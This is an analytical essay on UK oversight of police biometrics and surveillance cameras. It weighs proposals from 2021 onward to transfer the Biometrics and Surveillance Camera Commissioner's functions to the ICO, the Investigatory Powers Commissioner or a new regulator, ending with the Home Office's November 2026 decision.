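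The Information Commissioner can authorise staff to carry out almost any of the ICO's functions, but Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reads the law as requiring the Biometrics Commissioner to review each national security determination personally. The police made 497 of these determinations in 2018 and 398 in 2019. If the role had moved to the ICO, the Information Commissioner would therefore have had to read hundreds of files a year, any of which could affect a terrorism investigation, while running a regulator responsible for the whole economy. Hall rejected the alternative of having ministers give the job to a member of the ICO's staff. The Information Commissioner appoints the staff and sets their pay, so he thought such a person would not be independent enough for a quasi-judicial role.

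Parliament could solve that problem by creating a deputy with a separate appointment and separate powers. But the Biometrics Commissioner would then still exist, with an office at the ICO, and the government would have simplified very little. In the same consultation, the government proposed replacing the ICO's single commissioner with a board. That change makes the ICO less suitable for the functions, because Parliament would have to specify who reads the files after a transfer.

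Hall also worried about a proposed power for ministers to set strategic priorities to which the ICO must have regard, which he thought inconsistent with a quasi-judicial role. Defenders of the move have a better answer to this objection. The UK government said in the consultation that the priorities would not bind the ICO and that its statutory functions would take precedence in any conflict, and it repeated in 2022 that the ICO would not be legally bound to follow them. Ministers could not have used the power to decide a case, although that might not have reassured people whose DNA the police were keeping.

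Sampson also saw a conflict of interest. If the ICO consented to the police keeping a man's fingerprints, and he later wanted to complain that they were misusing his data, he would have to complain to the office that had approved their keeping it. This could easily happen in ordinary criminal cases but is less likely in national security cases, where the person seldom knows there is anything to complain about.

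The ICO could reduce the conflict by giving the two jobs to different teams, and the man could still go to court. Sampson's own comparisons also weaken the objection. He conceded that the Forensic Science Regulator, which he thought a more natural home than the ICO, would have "the same obvious conflicts". He and both his predecessors preferred the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office for the casework, but the United Nations had expressed reservations about that office because it both authorises and oversees surveillance. The conflict would therefore arise wherever these jobs were combined. It is more awkward at the ICO because handling the public's complaints about data is one of its main functions.

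### Matters outside data protection

For the camera role, Sampson relied mostly on harms that data protection law does not cover. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *How Many Commissioners Does it Take* (2021), he wrote that people may stay away from a protest because they think the police will photograph them or record their number plates. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The ICO can consider it to some extent when assessing whether filming a crowd is necessary and proportionate. But Sampson observed that people can be put off just by thinking a police camera is present. If that camera is switched off, it processes no personal data, so the ICO would have nothing to regulate.

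He also mentioned a murderer who had filmed himself abusing bodies in a hospital mortuary. Data protection law covers only living people, and as far as Sampson could see the man had not broken its principles. The case illustrates a gap in the law but is a poor argument for keeping the commissioner, because the Code covers surveillance cameras in public places and would not have applied to the man's recordings either.

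His other examples vary in strength:

- **Discrimination.** Facial recognition software may be less accurate for some groups, and the police may use a device more often on some people than on others. The ICO treats biased software as a data protection problem, and told the Home Office in 2026 that the existing law already requires the police to identify and eliminate bias. It has less to say about which neighbourhoods officers choose to patrol.
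- **Custody images.** Sampson listed the police's retention of unconvicted people's photographs as something other than a data protection matter. This is hard to accept, since keeping an identifiable person's picture is processing personal data, and the ICO had criticised the practice in 2019.
- **Supplier ethics.** Some surveillance companies had links to widespread human rights abuses, according to findings by Parliament. A council could buy their cameras and run them in full compliance with data protection law, so this is his best example. The commissioner had not got far with it, however. IFSEC Insider's *Surveillance Camera Commissioner hits out at merger proposals* reports that the government rejected his attempts to put ethical considerations into the Code.

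Sampson also thought that a data regulator's usual attitude, which he summed up as "just because you can doesn't mean you should", might be wrong for policing. The state has a duty to take practical steps to protect people from serious crime, and he argued that the police must at least consider facial recognition for that purpose. The government's proposals partly addressed this concern by including a duty on the ICO to have regard to public safety.

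The broader reply is that absorption would have transferred the commissioner's functions along with the title. Parliament can give the ICO work unrelated to data protection, as it did with freedom of information. *Response of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to the ICO consultation* (Sampson, 2023) objects that some of the main questions of public trust lie beyond the ICO's "current remit", but Parliament can change that remit. The harder question is whether the ICO would do the extra work properly.

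### Dilution and independence

Sampson expected the functions to get less attention at the ICO. Besides advising on the Code, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner dealt with technical standards, certification, universities and the camera industry. The Commissioner also chaired a group on automatic number plate recognition, a police system then recording some 60 million hits a day. Clive Walker, an emeritus professor of law at Leeds who specialises in terrorism, told Sampson, "I fear that the issue would be drowned in the ICO." Walker was thinking particularly of national security, where the Biometrics Commissioner had uncovered many defects. The public can't see most of this work, so nobody outside would notice if a busy regulator neglected it.

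The evidence for dilution consists mostly of predictions by people who knew the work well. Sampson cited some supporting experience in his *Letter from the Commissioner to the ICO25 consultation team*, about the ICO's plans for the following years. He wrote that the ICO's staff were already covering more subjects than they had capacity for, and that pressing ones ended up "parked". The ICO's funding condition is an obvious answer, but money for extra staff doesn't guarantee that managers will keep them on the same subject.

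When the commissioner's post was vacant in 2024 and 2025, national security retention cases piled up because nobody else could review them. Supporters of the merger can fairly argue that a large organisation copes better than a small one when someone leaves. That is true for advice on cameras, but the retention reviews would still stop during a vacancy if the law continued to reserve them for one person. Parliament could fix that by allowing a deputy to act, without moving the post.

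Sampson also objected that an ICO employee would replace an independent appointee. The employee would have a manager and would not necessarily report to Parliament. This loss of independence matters most in casework, for the reasons Hall gave. But the commissioner was never very independent of the government. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing, appoints the commissioner, and Sampson's first term was only two years. The monarch appoints the head of the ICO on the government's recommendation, after an open competition. In its 2022 response, the UK government kept that method for the ICO's new chair and dropped its plan for ministers to appoint the chief executive. A transfer might therefore have moved the functions further from the Home Office while making the person who carried them out less independent.

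Sampson quoted Plastow's description of the Scottish system, in which the Scottish Parliament nominates the commissioner and ministers cannot direct them. The commissioner writes a statutory code on police biometrics and has powers to secure compliance with it. Plastow contrasted this arrangement with a data regulator, but it also differed from Sampson's own post, which had neither parliamentary nomination nor those powers.

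### Devolution

Policing is devolved to Scotland and Northern Ireland but national security is not, so the Biometrics Commissioner's national security reviews cover the whole UK. In November 2021, *Fraser Sampson and Brian Plastow's joint letter to members of government* warned ministers and others in Scotland and Northern Ireland about the consequences of transferring the commissioner's functions to the ICO.

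Their argument about Scotland was partly one of principle. The Scottish Parliament had decided that police biometrics were more than a data protection matter and had created a commissioner to complement the ICO. The Parliament's definition of biometric data even includes the physical samples from which the data come, because Scotland has no Forensic Science Regulator. The argument was also practical, since Scottish legislation names the UK Biometrics Commissioner among those the Scottish commissioner must consult.

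The Northern Ireland Assembly had passed its own rules on keeping DNA and fingerprints in 2013, but they had never come into force. Officials feared that deleting unconvicted people's records would harm investigations into deaths during the Troubles. Ministers in Belfast were also considering a wider role for a Northern Ireland biometrics commissioner. Sampson thought all this would make it very challenging to move the commissioner's functions into the ICO.

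Sampson and Plastow conceded that a transfer might simplify jurisdiction, because the ICO already regulated police data throughout the UK. Sampson added in his own response that it would remove the need for some secondary legislation on data that moves between Scotland and the rest of the UK. That saving looks doubtful, as the proposal left the Scottish commissioner in place. The difficulties are not decisive either, because Parliament could amend references to the old post, and Northern Ireland would have to settle its retention rules whoever reviewed the police. The letter also argued that nobody could judge whether the functions would fit the new ICO until it had a blueprint. This made sense in 2021 but no longer applies, because the new body now exists.

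### The two posts considered separately

The objections about regulation, conflict of interest and personal independence apply mainly to the Biometrics Commissioner's casework, because the Surveillance Camera Commissioner advises organisations and does not decide individual cases. Devolution matters more for the casework too, because the national security reviews extend to Scotland and Northern Ireland. For the camera role, the main difficulties are the harms outside data protection law and the risk of neglect. A wider statutory remit with protected funding could have resolved much of both problems. Neglect would do more damage in the casework, where the people affected cannot see it.

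The government had a reasonable case for moving the camera role but a poor one for moving the casework. The posts are legally separate, so Parliament could have transferred only one, but question 5.8.2 did not offer that choice. In June 2022 the government dropped its plan to move several of the commissioner's main functions to the ICO. Sampson welcomed the decision as half the job in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Professor Sampson praises government on a decent job* (2022).

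## Other designs for oversight considered since 2021

The June 2022 decision did not settle who would decide retention cases, who would set and monitor standards for public cameras, or who would enforce them. In *Biometrics Commissioner praises government on a 'decent job'*, published the same day, Sampson called the decision sensible "as far as it goes" but warned that the job was "only half done". The government had ruled out giving the DNA and fingerprint work to the ICO. It promised to explore giving some of it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and to remove "duplication" between the ICO and the camera role.

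The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who decides retention cases | Who sets and monitors camera standards | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Open; some experts wanted the Surveillance Camera Code to move too | ICO, under data protection law |
| Scottish model | A judge, or the UK Biometrics Commissioner in national security cases | A separate commissioner, for police images only | The separate commissioner and the ICO |
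| Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (2022 to 2024) | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Nobody, because the bill repealed the Code | ICO, under data protection law |
| New body announced in 2026 | Probably the new body | The government writes the police code and the new body monitors compliance | The new body, through the courts in extreme cases, and probably the ICO |

### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner

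The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the use of covert powers such as phone interception by the police and intelligence agencies. In his 2021 response as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Sampson noted that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office describes its job as ensuring that investigatory powers are "used in accordance with the law and in the public interest". He thought the same words described the Biometrics Commissioner's job almost exactly. Both offices have UK-wide national security functions and examine intrusive police powers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office is also a judicial body, so deciding cases would not be new to it.

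The move would have another advantage, which became clear only after the commissioner's post had stood empty. Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, noted that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a deputy and several judicial commissioners who can take on delegated functions. A vacancy would therefore not stop the reviews. The judicial commissioners would still have considerably more work. In 2022 Sampson asked who would take the "100+ decisions per month" on national security determinations. His figure looks high, since the published totals for January 2021 to March 2022 work out at about 62 a month, but even that would mean reviewing many intelligence files on top of approving surveillance warrants.

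Sampson reported the United Nations' reservation that this office both authorises surveillance and oversees it. An office that has approved a measure may be reluctant to conclude later that it should have refused. The criticism dates from a June 2018 visit by Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to privacy. He was otherwise complimentary, and in *Visit to the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Cannataci, 2021) he welcomed "important improvements in privacy safeguards" and recommended entrenching the powers of oversight bodies.

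The reservation is a weak reason for leaving retention cases where they are. The Biometrics Commissioner already consents to retention in ordinary criminal cases and reviews how the police use that power, so a transfer would continue an existing problem. The national security reviews are closer to pure oversight, because the police have already decided. Sampson identified a more specific drawback: the work might lose some of the freedom of an independent appointee, such as reporting to Parliament.

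### The Forensic Science Regulator and the Scottish model

Sampson preferred the Forensic Science Regulator to the ICO. He reasoned that the police use biometrics and cameras mainly to investigate crime and prosecute offenders, which is the regulator's field. The regulator sets quality standards for forensic science in England and Wales, and can investigate a police force and issue a compliance notice if the force's forensic work poses a substantial risk to the criminal justice system. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner has no equivalent power.

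This design is much better suited to deciding whether a match is reliable enough for a court than whether the police should be scanning a street. A live facial recognition alert usually leads an officer to speak to someone, and the match may never become evidence. A system could also pass every scientific test while the force used it on far too many people.

Scotland's separate commissioner works with a statutory code, which the Scottish Parliament approved in November 2022. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* explains that the Scottish framework covers every kind of image and recording the police use. It therefore already applied to live facial recognition in December 2025, although the Scottish police had not deployed it. According to Biometric Update's *Scottish biometrics commissioner lays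 out blueprint for regulating police use of biometrics*, the Scottish legislation also allows the definition of biometric data to be changed as technology develops. In England and Wales, the Biometrics Commissioner's remit still covers only DNA and fingerprints.

The Scottish commissioner can issue a compliance notice to a police body that breaks the code, and can report the body to the Court of Session if it ignores the notice. But the commissioner does not decide retention cases. Sampson wrote that in Scotland a judge handles the equivalent of the Biometrics Commissioner's cases on people arrested but not charged, and he reviewed Scotland's national security determinations himself. Copying the Scottish post would therefore give England and Wales a stronger standard-setter, but they would need someone else to do the casework.

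It would not cover council cameras either. Scotland's public CCTV comes under a 2011 framework. Liang (2026) reported in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that live facial recognition and AI video analysis had made the framework outdated. England and Wales, by contrast, have a statutory code for council cameras, but their commissioner cannot enforce it.

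### The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill

The government introduced its own design in July 2022, in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, and replaced the bill with a revised version in March 2023. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill* (2023), a letter from Sampson to the MPs examining the revised bill, explains what would have happened to his functions:

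- **Retention cases.** Clause 104 abolished the Biometrics Commissioner, and the casework went to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.
- **Cameras.** Clause 105 abolished the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and repealed the government's duty to publish the Code.
- **General review of police biometrics.** Nobody inherited the job of visiting forces and checking how they kept and used DNA and fingerprints. On such work the office had dealt with a large collection of foreign law enforcement records that police were keeping unlawfully.

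Sampson said the policy behind the clauses treated police cameras in public places as only a data protection matter, which the general data protection regime would regulate well enough without extra commissioners. That view was partly right, since the ICO already regulated footage in which people were recognisable. Home Office officials also suggested informally that bodies such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission could take on some of the remaining responsibilities. Sampson replied that no organisation could say whether it was ready for responsibilities that nobody had described.

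Sampson's main example was Chinese surveillance equipment. In November 2022 the government told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law. Sampson believed his office had been instrumental in this, and said the security minister had acknowledged its work. Neither the Investigatory Powers Commissioner nor the new Information Commission would have been responsible for raising such concerns. But government security officials had carried out their own review, so the government might have made the same decision without him.

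Sampson also commissioned a study of the gaps from two academics who specialise in surveillance, Pete Fussey and William Webster. He attached their interim findings to his letter. One expert they interviewed remarked that although the government had consulted on absorption, the bill "just deals with extinction". Fussey and Webster expected several losses:

- The Code would go, along with the national strategy that put it into practice and the work on raising standards among camera manufacturers and users.
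- Nobody would have a duty to update the commissioner's guidance on police facial recognition. It covered ethics, human decision-making and who should authorise a deployment, and police chiefs had incorporated it into their own guidance.
- Automatic number plate recognition would lose the advisory group that the commissioner had set up. The network had grown with little data protection scrutiny, and estimates suggested that it would soon collect 100 million records a day.
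- The commissioner's reports to Parliament would end, leaving the public with less information about police surveillance.

They also objected to how the bill divided oversight of biometrics. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner would have overseen fingerprints and DNA, which are old and fairly uncontroversial, while facial recognition would have had no dedicated overseer. Ministers had recently combined the two commissioner posts because biometrics and surveillance were converging. Several interviewees thought that moving the Code to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner as well would fill most of the gaps, since new technology was making overt and covert surveillance harder to distinguish.

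The study came from interested parties in one sense, since Sampson was defending functions the bill would abolish and Webster later became the commissioner. Fussey and Webster acknowledged that the 2012 Act does not mention many of the activities they valued. Successive commissioners had developed these activities while carrying out broader duties, and a less energetic successor could have dropped them without any change in the law.

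Repealing the Code would have been a more serious loss. The government had revised it in response to *Bridges*, and the bill would have removed it soon afterwards. Live facial recognition would not automatically have become unlawful, because after that ruling police could still have relied on their own published policies for rules about watchlists and locations. National guidance would also have remained, but the police write it themselves.

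The bill was still in the House of Lords when the prime minister called a general election in May 2024, and it lapsed when Parliament closed. The incoming Labour government revived much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but left out the plan for the commissioners, which Parliament had not rejected. The Act changed the ICO instead. Besides creating the new board, it provided for a power to compel witnesses to attend interviews and allowed the regulator to approve codes of conduct for law enforcement organisations, as the ICO noted in 2026.

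Both commissioner posts and the Code survived, but the government was slow to fill the posts. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that the camera post was vacant for fifteen months, from August 2024 until Webster took over on 1 November 2025.

### The proposal for a single new body

A month after Webster started, the government proposed replacing the commissioner's role. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), which ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, suggested a "one stop shop" for overseeing police use of biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office expected the new body to combine and build on the roles of the commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. To show how complicated the existing rules were, it said that a Croydon resident who wanted to understand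 the legal basis for live facial recognition on the local high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and a collection of local force documents.

The Home Office listed twelve powers and duties that the body might have. They included issuing codes of practice, demanding information, investigating misuse, receiving complaints, issuing compliance notices and seeking injunctions, but not issuing fines. The Home Office's *Options assessment* added that the body could advise the police. It would therefore have combined advice with enforcement, which had been the main attraction in 2021 of moving the camera role to the ICO.

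It also did not mention retention cases, although Webster assumed that these would move to the new body. He asked for legislation allowing other people to decide these cases when the head of the body was absent, so that a vacancy could not create another backlog. He also wanted clear statutory rules on how long police could keep facial images. Brian Plastow, the Scottish commissioner, supported the merger too.

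The ICO had no objection in principle to merging the commissioner with the Forensic Science Regulator. But when the Home Office asked whether one body could perform all the functions, the ICO answered "Disagree" and said it assumed it would keep its role under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act. One function on the Home Office's list was investigating unjustified interference with people's rights under data protection law, which is already the ICO's job. The ICO warned that the two regulators might make inconsistent or contradictory decisions.

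For example, a force might follow the new body's code when building a watchlist, and the ICO might still find that it had broken data protection law because including some of the people was not strictly necessary. To prevent this, the ICO wanted Parliament to put detailed rules on facial recognition into the legislation, so that both regulators would apply the same ones. If the government preferred to use codes, the ICO wanted the Home Secretary to write them, with a duty to consult the ICO and a vote in Parliament. It also suggested formal agreements between the regulators about who would do what.

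Webster wanted the new body to have more authority. It would own the codes, including the Surveillance Camera Code, have "regulatory primacy" over law enforcement, crime prevention and public safety, and approve certain high-risk uses in advance. Primacy would make it clear to police forces whose view to follow, but it could weaken the ICO's control over police data. The ICO warned that if its oversight were reduced, the European Union might decide that the UK no longer protected personal data adequately, which would hamper police cooperation. A single regulator for police biometrics would therefore be hard to create without duplicating the ICO's work or taking some of it away.

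The two offices also disagreed, though less sharply, about scope. The Home Office had proposed a regime that covered only law enforcement, leaving shops and most council systems to the ICO. Webster objected that the police get much of their footage from cameras they do not own, and predicted a "two-tier" system with strict rules for the police and looser ones for everyone else. The ICO accepted that police use of other organisations' systems needed clear rules, but wanted further consultation before the government extended the regime beyond law enforcement. Sampson, by then out of office, was less impressed by the whole plan, and in *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog* described the proposed body as one that would oversee "some uses of some biometrics for some law enforcement purposes".

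### The government's decision in November 2026

The government received 1,261 submissions online and 588 by email, but did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In its response of 4 November, the Home Office promised the new body powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. It also extended the proposed framework beyond law enforcement to other public bodies.

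*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office news release issued the same day, says the new body will advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies. "In extreme cases" it will be able to take enforcement action that could end in a court injunction against a force. This power may be slower than the ICO's enforcement notice, because the new body would have to persuade a judge first, whereas the ICO can order a force to stop, subject to appeal.

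The government will write a statutory code for the police in consultation with the new body. This is closer to what the ICO asked for than to Webster's idea of a regulator that controls its own codes. A separate statutory code will cover businesses that use facial recognition against crime, such as shops trying to catch thieves. The government also promised a law requiring police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. That would make part of what the ICO told police forces in 2019 a legal requirement, although the effect would depend on how strong the grounds for that belief had to be.

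The ICO will probably keep its functions. The Home Office named only the commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator when it proposed the merger, and its November news release does not mention the ICO. In his 17 November statement as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Webster called for clear coordination with "other regulators" to avoid duplication and gaps, so he evidently did not expect the new body to replace them all. The legislation will have to specify which regulator takes the lead where remits overlap.

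Webster strongly supported the plan, particularly the compliance powers, the coverage of other public services and the code for businesses. His remaining questions were mostly about how it would work. He asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the Act and which the government would leave to the code, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable. He also asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise, and who would enforce the commercial code. If the new body does, shops will have two regulators instead of one.

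Civil liberties groups wanted tighter limits on police facial recognition, and some wanted the police to stop using it while Parliament decided on those limits. Liberty welcomed the promise of a dedicated legal framework in the King's Speech but said that safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached high streets. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complained that facial recognition had spread through policing and business without specific legislation. When the consultation opened, the group's director, Silkie Carlo, had called for the police to stop using the technology until the consultation ended. The government instead spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to forces.

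Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* went further and argued for banning most uses. A regulator can meet that demand only if the law it enforces is restrictive. An active regulator with a permissive code would make police use more consistent but might not reduce it.

The government intends to create the new body through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced when Webster commented on 17 November. The news release does not say who will decide retention cases, so his request for deputies also depends on the bill.
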